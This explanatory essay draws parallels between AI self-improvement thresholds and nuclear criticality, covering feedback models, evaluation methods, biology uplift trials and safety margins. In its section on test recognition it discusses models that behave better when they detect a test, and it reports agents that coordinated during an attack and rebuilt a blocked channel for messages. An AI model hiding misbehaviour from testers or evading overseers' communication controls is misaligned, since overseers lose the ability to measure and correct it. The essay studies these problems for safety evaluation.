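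The AI threshold only partly resembles that of a nuclear assembly. A chain reaction without a neutron source dies out when k is below 1, whereas AI systems below their threshold keep improving, possibly very fast. With a fixed number of people and chips, though, their percentage growth rate would fall over time.

### How the feedback loops add up

The model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) centers on algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers find ways to reach the same ability with less training compute. Such discoveries have cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700.

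Efficiency affects the rate of new discoveries in two ways. Past discoveries can make the next ones easier, by providing better tools, or harder, by using up the easy ideas. Efficiency also makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems speed up research. The model describes each link with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives the strength of that loop, and adding the loops gives the total. In simplified notation, acceleration sustains itself when

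s + p × q > 1.

Here s is the direct effect of efficiency on the rate of discovery, q is the effect of efficiency on AI capability, and p is the effect of AI capability on the rate of discovery.

For example, if s is 0.3, p is 0.5 and q is 0.8, the total is 0.7. Each tenfold increase in efficiency would then halve its percentage growth rate, assuming no growth in outside inputs. If AI became twice as useful in research, p would rise to 1.0 and the total to 1.1. A tenfold increase in efficiency would then raise the growth rate by about a quarter.

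In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect alone has been well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more research. In AI, the loop through AI capability may or may not be strong enough to make up the difference.

### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

To estimate the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors that are easier to measure:

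return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1.

The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index. One unit of efficiency is a 2.7-fold increase, or an increase of 1 in its natural logarithm. "Research effort" combines human researchers, AI researchers and the compute used for experiments.

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, so the return is 1. For the last factor, they find that the index rises about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The gain in research effort per point must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

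At exactly that gain per point, tripling efficiency would add about seven points to the index, and the better AI systems would triple research effort. That would be just enough to keep efficiency growing at the same rate without more people or chips. A larger gain per point would make efficiency grow faster.

The 9% figure comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers at all. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4 (1.39) by 16 gives 0.087, or about 9% per point.

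Dividing 9% by 15% gives about 0.6, but this ratio is not the AI equivalent of k because it leaves out the direct effect s, which the rearrangement moved into the return to research. If s is 0.5, the total is about 0.8. If s is −1, because discoveries quickly become harder, the total is about 0.1. Both cases reach the threshold at 15% per point, but the total is closer to the threshold in the first case.

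Neither percentage is reliable. The 15% depends heavily on the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, for which Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates. The table shows what each estimate would imply if research effort still tripled every year, though only the 15% is their own result.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
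|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would already be above the threshold. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold, to about 23% if effort grew fivefold each year and efficiency threefold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, so effort may well be growing faster than the paper assumes.

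The fourfold gain behind the 9% is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It also measures only the productivity of engineers, who are one part of research effort. Both errors are on the safe side because they overstate how close AI research is to the threshold. Averaging over 16 points may have the opposite effect. If the entire gain came during the last eight points, it would be 17% per point over that range, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has probably been increasing, so the average is weak evidence about the next model.

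The calculation also leaves out money. More capable systems earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to make the next systems more capable. Adding these loops would make self-sustaining acceleration easier to reach, though they probably work more slowly.

Acceleration could also stop soon after it starts. Suppose training requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, and further improvements to that process barely matter. Shortages of data or of compute for experiments could have a similar effect. AI might also become much better at optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, without improving as much at other work. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose", but they do not think the evidence for any of these limits is strong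 enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold by asking what happens to a small improvement. His reproduction number is

R = χa/σ.

The recursive gain, a, measures how much an increase in AI research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing were lost. Operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, review and training. Frontier hardening, σ, measures how quickly further progress gets harder as ability rises. When R is above 1, the benefits of an improvement outweigh the extra difficulty, so its effects grow from one development cycle to the next.

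If a is 2, χ is 0.4 and σ is 1, then R is 0.8. A company that reviewed and adopted AI-generated ideas more efficiently could raise χ to 0.55 and R to 1.1, even if its AI systems became no more capable. The threshold therefore does not correspond to a fixed level of capability, and tests of the model alone could miss the crossing.

To see how fast the effects grow, suppose an improvement puts AI ability slightly ahead of the course it would otherwise have followed. Burtsev's equation for this lead, ξ, is

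dξ/dt = −vσ ξ(t) + vχa ξ(t − τ),

where v is the speed of progress and τ is the delay before an improvement starts to help develop the next system. The first term shrinks the lead because more advanced problems are harder, and the second increases it because better AI helps with research. Just above the threshold, the lead grows at a yearly rate of approximately

vσ(R − 1)/(1 + vσRτ).

With a delay of six months, as in Burtsev's main scenarios, and an illustrative vσ of 1 per year, the growth rate at R = 1.1 is 0.065 per year, so the lead takes about 11 years to double. Ordinary differences between successive models would hide such slow growth. If R then rose to 2, the lead would double in about 16 months.

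Progress can speed up without a crossing. More money or compute can raise v, but v multiplies both terms of the equation, so R stays the same. The delay also limits how fast the lead can grow. At R = 1.1, the lead would take at least about 3.6 years to double at any speed of research, unless the delay became shorter.

Feedback can speed up progress even when R is below the threshold of 1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, AI would take 24 years without feedback to reach an illustrative level of broad competence. Weak feedback, with R always below 1, shortens this to about 21 years. Stronger feedback shortens it to about 13 years. It raises R slightly above 1 for a while, but R falls below 1 again well before AI reaches that level. Burtsev chose these values to compare possible mechanisms, not as forecasts.

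### Several laboratories can cross the threshold together

Laboratories also learn from one another through published research, shared software and people changing jobs. Suppose two equally advanced laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and each also gains 0.4 units of improvement from every unit the other makes. If both improve by one unit, each then gains another 1.1 units. Their combined reproduction number is therefore 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1, although each laboratory would be below it alone.

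When there are more laboratories and their exchanges are unequal, Burtsev arranges these numbers in a matrix and uses its largest eigenvalue as R for the whole group. In the two-laboratory example, the matrix has rows (0.7, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.7), and its largest eigenvalue is 1.1.

An evaluator who measured only what happens inside one company could therefore conclude that AI research was safely below the threshold even though the industry as a whole had crossed it. The exchange between companies would be hard to measure, because they keep much of their research secret and may not know how much they have learned from competitors.

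### Why this is not yet like reading a neutron counter

Burtsev's equation has a close parallel to subcritical multiplication, which he does not derive. Suppose something adds a small, steady push, P, to the rate of progress. Below the threshold, the lead eventually settles at a level where its rate of change is zero:

0 = −vσξ + vχaξ + P.

Since χa = Rσ, this gives

ξ = P/(vσ(1 − R)).

The effect of the push is proportional to 1/(1 − R), the same form as 1/(1 − k) for neutrons. In principle, an evaluator could apply the same push at several stages of development, plot the inverse of its effect, and extrapolate to zero to predict when R will reach 1, as reactor operators do for k.

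AI companies have no steady source because they keep adding researchers, chips and money, and each addition changes the rate of progress. A reactor operator can also count neutrons directly, but a company cannot observe ξ. ξ is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the push, and the company sees only what happened.

Waiting for the effect to settle would take too long. With the same speed and delay as before, a lead at R = 0.9 would take more than 30 years to reach 90% of its final level. AI companies replace their models every few months, so R would change many times before then.

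Even a good series of measurements might not predict when R will cross the threshold. R can rise when AI contributes more to research and fall when the remaining problems become harder, so there is no reason to expect it to follow a straight line. Burtsev says nobody has directly estimated the strength of recursive gain, operational closure or frontier hardening.

### What laboratories have measured

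The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic, in which METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

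Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but is very uncertain. METR thinks the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could argue there was a single jump and no lasting change in pace. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details are commercially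 sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

A doubled pace is strong evidence that AI helps with research, but it does not show that the feedback has passed the threshold. If AI doubled the pace of research but further improvements in AI added nothing, research would then stop accelerating. To detect self-sustaining acceleration, METR would need to know how much each further improvement adds to the pace when the number of people and chips stays the same.

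Surveys of researchers give much higher figures. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort. But the estimate could be accurate and still fit the smaller speed-up for the company. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the work as a whole would go only 1.8 times as fast.

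Other measures mostly count activity. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that lines of code added per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of compute devoted to AI coding shows how much more the company uses AI for this work, but doesn't measure how much research it gets from that use.

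Comparing the research decisions of AI models and humans comes closer to measuring how much the models help research. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The comparison doesn't show how much those choices improved the next model.

### How far away the threshold might be

Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, a much larger gap than the one between 9% and 15%. In the formula of Cunningham and colleagues, a gap that large would mean that productivity rose only 1.3 to 1.6 times over the same 16 index points, instead of fourfold. The survey is unreliable enough that the gain could be that small.

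Naam relies partly on the OpenAI task records from the previous section. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. A project that required 20 such tasks in a row would have about a 5% chance of success if nobody corrected mistakes. Naam also notes that Anthropic reported that AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the company's research tasks but completed none entirely on its own.

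These figures are a good argument against fully automatic research in the near future. They are weaker evidence against self-sustaining acceleration, which can happen with people still involved. If researchers can quickly correct the AI's mistakes, each better model could still considerably speed up the development of the next.

Economic evidence also supports Naam's view. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that Garicano and Imas conclude that ideas in AI research are probably becoming harder to find. In Burtsev's model, this means a larger σ and a lower R. METR, by contrast, saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but has little confidence in that conclusion.

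Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines what would happen after the threshold is crossed. Some models predict that AI capability would become infinite at a definite date. Ord shows that this can happen only if the generation time (the time needed to go around the feedback loop once) shrinks rapidly towards zero.

Suppose AI researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so the speed would become infinite at the end of the fourth year. If no doubling could take less than three months, speed would eventually double four times a year instead. Ord thinks such a minimum is likely, because training and testing a new system always take some time.

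This makes the most extreme outcome less likely, but it does not make crossing the threshold safe. A 16-fold increase every year would still be extraordinary. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of progress into one year.

He also doubts that local measurements can predict the long-run course of the process. A total elasticity above 1 today is evidence for an explosion, but the total could fall later, and a total below 1 could rise. Small errors matter most near the threshold. At a total of 0.95, a tenfold increase in efficiency would lower efficiency's growth rate by 11%, while at 1.05 it would raise that rate by 12%. Evaluators would need to detect this difference even though published estimates of efficiency growth range from 2.5-fold to tenfold per year.

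Companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing their generation times, as Ord suggests, and their spending on each part of research. Cunningham and colleagues also propose randomised experiments to measure how much productivity improves with better models. A company could give some teams a new model and others its predecessor, then compare their results.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose the two models differ by one index point, and research output typically varies between teams by half its average. An 80% chance of detecting a 15% gain would then require about 175 teams in each group, and distinguishing 15% from 9% would require more than 1,000. Comparing models several points apart would require far fewer teams, but it would measure the average gain over those points and could miss a recent rise. The 9% estimate may have missed one for the same reason.

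## What small-scale tests miss about full systems

The methods described so far extend test results to a larger model, a later date or a greater number of uses. They can fail because the forecaster chose the wrong curve or, even with the right curve, because the test results misrepresent the full system.

Small-scale tests can fail to predict the dangers of a full system for four main reasons. Testers may not bring out everything a model can do. The test may measure a skill only loosely related to the harm. The model may recognise the test and behave differently. Or the full system may involve effects that are absent at small scale or too weak to detect.

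### Weak elicitation

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test set-up and 99.9% with another on the same day. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The other set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses the record when it gets too long.

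The two headline scores are not directly comparable because they come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the full results allow a fair comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

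When both set-ups use the same reasoning effort, the gap between them is 36 points at the maximum setting and about 80 at the low one. At maximum effort, the weaker standard set-up cost $26,098 and the other cost $17,332, so the difference did not come from spending more.

The standard column also has a misleading plateau, caused by the set-up. Starting from low effort, each step up adds less than the one before: 21 points, then 16, 4.5 and 3.4. A tester with only these figures would probably conclude that the model could not get much above 65 or 70%, but the same model had almost no trouble with the games once it could keep its reasoning.

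OpenAI had found the cause a few weeks earlier, using a previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official set-up discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The set-up also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra also support this explanation.

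ARC Prize has good reason to keep the standard set-up, which allows a fair comparison between companies. But the higher score is more relevant to predicting danger. OpenAI's products already use both settings, so ordinary users have the stronger version.

The problem dates back to at least 2024. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test from that year in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a certain kind. With a better set-up, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

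Testers also limit how much computing a model can use on each task, usually by capping the number of tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised these limits to between ten and a thousand times the usual level. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions from many subjects, they allowed 5 million tokens per attempt, compared with the 64,000 that evaluators typically allow. They also let models summarise earlier work when it grew too long, and submit new answers up to 999 times.

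Larger budgets substantially raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam, advanced mathematics, command-line tasks and cybersecurity. The gains were weaker on some other tasks, and McFadyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer attempts made results worse. They deliberately kept their techniques simple, so their scores are a lower bound on what a determined user could achieve.

In half of the main experiment, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct. This makes the test easier, because a model can eventually find the right answer by trying many. But someone breaking into a computer system gets the same feedback, because they can see whether each attempt worked. Leaving it out would make a test of that danger harder than the real task.

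A fixed budget can distort a trend as well as a single score. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually score higher at large budgets, and concluded that a fixed budget may understate ability more as models advance. Suppose three successive models score 20%, 40% and 60% with a large budget, but 18%, 30% and 42% with the usual one. If the danger level is 80% and both trends continue, the fourth model reaches it with the large budget, but only the seventh does with the usual one.

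Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the test has not reached the model's limit. A flat curve is less informative, as Astra's results show, because a time limit or poor handling of the model's earlier work can flatten it, so changing the set-up is a better check.

OpenAI noticed the problem because GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on simple puzzles, even though it had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. Reading records of its attempts then revealed what was wrong. A tester who looked only at the score would have had no reason to read those records.

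### Scores that stand in for harm

A test can measure a skill accurately and still predict harm poorly. Nobody can safely test whether a novice would succeed in making a biological weapon, so testers use a proxy, such as written questions about laboratory work. Kearns says such a test needs construct validity, a term from psychology meaning that a measurement accurately reflects what it is supposed to measure.

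In 2025, models scored up to 60% above the expert baseline on open-ended questions in written biology tests, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer. With AI models, the novices were about four times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9) and beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

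*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a similar result for written plans. Novices with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, enough to raise a 10% chance to about 34%.

Hands-on work gave a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a series of practical tasks. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

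Zhang and colleagues had used several of the same models, so differences between models cannot explain much of the contrast. The written tests overestimated what novices would achieve in a laboratory, which is the safer error. Specialists and highly rated forecasters also overestimated it in a companion survey, predicting success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it.

The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to measure the effect precisely, so it does not show that the models were safe. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

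Hong and colleagues later combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a slight disadvantage, no effect, and a gain large enough to worry about. People in the AI group also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

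Part of the problem may have been how the novices used the models. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often did better than novices using them. More practice, or software that generated better questions for them, could therefore help novices get more from the same models.

The models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations and notebooks from the trial. They found that the mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models were also much worse at handling badly written questions.

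In the original count, 56 people in the AI group got one planning step right, and 12 of them (21%) completed the task. But according to the notebooks, only 29 used a plan that could have worked in their last attempt, and 12 out of 29 is 41%. Lack of practical skill was therefore probably a smaller obstacle than it first appeared, and bad advice a larger one. New models are much more likely to fix the bad advice than the lack of skill.

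Other evidence from 2025 is also less reassuring. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI's internal studies found novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks under some conditions. However, Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory, so their study excluded obtaining materials and setting up a lab, which a novice acting alone would also have to do.

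A proxy can also underestimate danger. A model may fail a written test that covers only one route to a harm and still help someone along another route. And a model that is useless to a novice could be enough for a trained scientist who needs help with only one step.

Testers can detect a bad proxy by measuring it alongside something closer to the harm, as the trial did, and checking whether the two rise together. One comparison is not enough, because the relationship may change as models improve. The trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, after developers had released better models. Recording how far each person gets would make repeat trials more informative, since very few people may finish.

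### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell tests from ordinary use may behave differently in the two, though testers usually assume it behaves the same. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary conversations, but never in one it recognises as a test. If it recognises half of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.5%. If it recognises 90%, they will measure 0.1%, and if it recognises 99%, 0.01%.

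A forecaster who saw those three rates in successive models would think that misbehaviour was disappearing, although the true rate had stayed at 1%. This error understates the danger, and running more test conversations of the same kind would not reduce it but only make the testers more confident in the wrong number.

Testers could at least foresee how serious the problem would become if the ability to recognise tests grew predictably with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) claims that it does, reporting a power law across 15 openly available models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion weights. In a power law, multiplying the size by a certain factor always multiplies the result by another fixed factor.

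The researchers compared each model's internal activity on prompts that resembled tests with its activity on prompts that resembled ordinary use. They used the average difference to build a probe for each layer, then tried the probes on 400 prompts from another collection. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen test prompt above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. For each model, they plotted the best layer's distance from 0.5 against the model's size.

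That distance can never exceed 0.5, so a rising power law cannot continue for long. If the distance were 0.1 for a model with 1 billion weights and 0.2 for one with 10 billion, the power law would give 0.4 at 100 billion and 0.8 at a trillion, which is above the limit. A usable forecast would need a curve that levels off, and the data do not show where it would level off.

The sample also has only two models with more than 20 billion weights. One of them, Google's Gemma with 27 billion, is an outlier by the paper's account, so the upper end of the trend depends heavily on a single Llama model with 70 billion.

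The choice of models makes the trend look more regular than it is. The researchers left out Alibaba's Qwen family, whose scores did not rise with size, because they suspected the models had been trained on some of the test material. That may be a good reason, but a forecaster would not know in advance whether the next model would behave like Qwen. Apart from Qwen, the paper names only ten models, not 15.

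Taking the best layer may also favour large models, which usually have more layers and so more chances of a high score by luck. If half of the 400 prompts were tests, a useless probe's AUROC would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.03 by chance, and the best of several dozen such probes could be noticeably further away. Because the researchers used the absolute distance from 0.5, a probe with an AUROC of 0.3 counts as much as one with 0.7, even though it ranks the prompts the wrong way round.

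Prompt format also mattered, with one model scoring substantially higher with the standard format for marking the parts of a conversation than with two alternatives. Weak elicitation can therefore affect measurements of test recognition too.

The paper gives no exponent for its power law, no uncertainty range and no hold-out test. A simple hold-out test would have been to fit the curve to models with up to 20 billion weights and predict the results for the two larger ones. Even a good result would only have supported predictions up to 70 billion weights, well short of the largest models.

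The data give some support to a more modest claim, that probes tend to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones more easily in the larger models in this sample. But Naidu and colleagues' experiments with small transformers showed that a probe can find information a model never uses. A high AUROC therefore does not mean that the model behaves differently in tests, and it does not measure how far off a test result is.

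To estimate that, testers have to compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in use. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI when they checked their forecasts against real conversations after release. Before release, testers can give a model the same task in two forms, one obviously a test and one that looks like ordinary work. Different results would suggest that the usual test is unreliable. If the results match, the model may behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, or it may have recognised the disguised test as well.

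### How xenon stopped the Hanford reactor

Accurate measurements of a small system can miss an effect that matters only in a large one. This happened in 1944 at Hanford, Washington, where du Pont had built B Reactor to make plutonium for atomic bombs. The reactor was designed to run at 250 megawatts, more than a million times the power of Chicago Pile-1, according to Voices of the Manhattan Project.

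The reactor started up at 10:48 p.m. on 26 September, according to the Department of Energy (2020). The next day the operators raised its power to 9 megawatts, a small fraction of the design power. About six hours later, it began to shut itself down. The physicist Leona Woods Marshall recalled that the reactor "went dead, just plain dead!" (*How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*, Los Alamos Daily Post).

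The cause was xenon-135. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays into xenon-135 over several hours, and xenon-135 absorbs neutrons extremely strongly. The xenon disappears in two ways. Some of it decays, with a half-life of about nine hours, and some of it absorbs a neutron and becomes a form that absorbs far fewer. The amount of xenon, X, stops changing when production equals removal:

aP = (λ + bP)X, so X = aP/(λ + bP).

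P is the reactor's power, λ is the decay rate, and a and b are constants. At very low power, bP is tiny compared with λ, so the amount of xenon is proportional to the power. At very high power, the amount of xenon levels off at a/b.

Suppose a large reactor runs at the power where bP equals λ, and xenon absorbs 2% of its neutrons. A similar pile at a millionth of that power would contain about 500,000 times less xenon, which would absorb 0.000004% of the neutrons. Fermi's team could not have measured such a small effect in Pile-1. The pile's first run also lasted only 28 minutes, far too short for the xenon to build up.

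The way the reactor failed helped identify the cause. In Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Control Room*, Crawford Greenewalt of du Pont describes plotting the decline that night and realising it had to come from radioactive decay. The physicist John Wheeler then proposed that iodine was decaying into xenon. Fermi confirmed this by calculation and worked out that the reactor could overcome the effect with more spare reactivity.

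The reactor could get this from extra fuel. The physicists had designed it with 1,500 fuel tubes, but du Pont built it with 2,004. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that some scientists had objected to the extra tubes as excessive caution. According to Physics Today, the reactor reached a steady power with about 1,950 tubes. It therefore needed roughly 450 of the 504 extra tubes. Du Pont had added about a third more tubes than the design called for, and adding only a fifth more would not have been enough.

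Accounts differ on who proposed the extra tubes and why. According to one in Physics Today, Fermi reportedly suggested them first and George Graves, a du Pont engineer, made the decision. Another in the same magazine credits a du Pont colleague who was following the normal practice of chemical engineers. In a third, from the Atomic Heritage Foundation, a man who worked with Graves recalls that the two of them warned du Pont's management during the design stage that the reactor would probably fail to reach its intended power.

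Wheeler had also warned that elements like xenon might absorb too many neutrons. Theory could therefore suggest what kind of effect to look for, even though the small piles could not show its size.

Xenon made B Reactor harder to keep critical, so low-power tests underestimated how much fuel it needed at full power. This error was on the safe side with respect to a runaway reaction, but adding fuel to overcome the xenon created its own danger. Xenon decays after a shutdown, which leaves the reactor with more fuel than it needs to go critical. The operators had to offset the excess with control rods and other neutron absorbers.

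Other new effects can be unsafe from the start. Pile-1 had no cooling water, but B Reactor needed a great deal, and the water absorbed neutrons. B Reactor went critical with 400 tubes loaded when they were dry, but needed about twice as many when they held water. Losing the water would therefore have pushed the reactor towards a runaway reaction, a danger that tests on Pile-1 could not have revealed.

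### Effects that appear only in larger AI systems

Larger AI models can also behave in ways that do not follow from the behavior of smaller ones. In 2022, a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks on which language models did worse as they grew, and it produced eleven. In one, the model was given a bet and its outcome and had to answer whether taking the bet had been the right decision. The correct answer depends on the odds, since a good bet can lose, but larger models increasingly based their answers on the outcome.

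Researchers at Google then tested PaLM, a model trained with about five times as much compute as the largest in the contest, on the eleven tasks. Scores continued to fall with size on only four tasks. On six others, they fell at first and then rose. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 reversed the trend on the betting task.

A likely explanation is that many of these tasks contain an easier, misleading task. Small models can do neither task and answer more or less at random. Medium-sized models can do only the easier one, here checking whether the bet paid off, so they consistently give the wrong answer. Large models can do the intended task. A forecaster who had tested only small and medium-sized models would have predicted that performance would keep falling, when it was about to improve. If the task had measured a dangerous skill, that forecast would have underestimated the risk from large models.

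A model that scores 30% on yes-or-no questions is doing worse than a coin toss, and over enough questions that is very unlikely to be luck. Reversing every answer would raise its score to 70%, so the model must already be using some of the relevant information, but wrongly. A score well below chance is therefore a reason to expect performance to change, and a forecaster should not treat it as evidence that the ability is far away.

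Running many copies of a model at once can have effects that running a single copy does not. In August 2026, METR investigated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face and found that OpenAI's agents had acted together in ways that tests of a single agent would not have shown. CSIS notes that the agents had built another channel for exchanging messages within days of OpenAI closing an earlier one.

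Testers can notice such effects by increasing the scale in stages and predicting the result of each stage before running it. The operators at Hanford knew roughly how the reactor should behave at 9 megawatts, so the steady loss of reactivity was an obvious anomaly. Developers could do the same with groups of ten, a hundred and a thousand agents. They would need to contain each group in case it did something new. They would also need to run it long enough for slow effects to appear, since a 28-minute trial of the reactor would have missed the xenon even at full power.

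## Safety margins and stopping rules

Small-scale tests always miss something, so anyone who acts on a prediction should stop some distance short of the predicted threshold. Nuclear engineers base part of this margin on past errors in their calculations, then add more for errors not yet found. AI developers have begun to set margins too, but they have much less evidence about how wrong their predictions are.

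### How nuclear engineers set a limit on k

Neutron counts help experimenters approach the threshold. Engineers at a reactor fuel factory want to keep every tank, pipe and storage rack well below it, even after a leak or a flood. They cannot fill each tank until it is nearly critical to find out how much it can safely hold, so they calculate k with a computer program.

To measure the program's errors, they run it on benchmark experiments, which are well-documented assemblies that experimenters have brought to k = 1. Guidance that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2025 says that thousands of such experiments are available. The average difference between the calculated and true values of k is the program's bias. If the program gives an average of 0.995 for assemblies that were exactly critical, the bias is −0.005. The highest calculated k that the engineers may accept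 is then

permitted k = 1 + bias − uncertainty in the bias − fixed margin.

With a bias of 0.005, an uncertainty of 0.010 and a fixed margin of 0.050, the highest acceptable calculated k is 1 − 0.005 − 0.010 − 0.050 = 0.935. A tank at this limit probably has a true k of about 0.940, because the program underestimates k by about 0.005. If the underestimate is as large as the uncertainty allows, the true k is 0.950, still 0.050 below 1.

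The uncertainty can matter much more than the bias. The NRC's 2001 *Guide for Validation of Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculational Methodology* works through an example with 25 experiments. The program's results averaged 0.9998, which is almost exactly right, with a typical error of about 0.0106. To be 95% confident that 95% of such results lie above the limit, engineers multiply this error by a factor that depends on the number of experiments. For 25 experiments the factor is 2.29, so the uncertainty is 0.024, more than a hundred times the bias. With ten experiments and the same typical error, the uncertainty would be 0.031.

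The average also hid a trend in this example. A line through the results fell from 1.006 for the experiments with the least hydrogen per atom of uranium-235 to 0.982 for those with the most. Before any fixed margin is subtracted, a single limit for the whole set is 0.976, but a limit that follows the trend drops to 0.952 at the hydrogen-rich end. Engineers who used the single limit there would unknowingly lose almost half of a 0.050 margin.

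The fixed margin covers errors that the benchmarks cannot reveal. NRC staff have generally accepted a margin of 0.05 for plants handling low-enriched uranium without asking for a detailed justification (*Notice of Availability of Interim Staff Guidance Documents For Fuel Cycle Facilities*, 2006). A plant that wants a smaller margin has to provide more evidence, and the minimum is 0.02. The staff chose that minimum because the underlying nuclear data are generally uncertain by 1 or 2%, and because programmers have occasionally found mistakes in the calculation programs that changed k by about as much.

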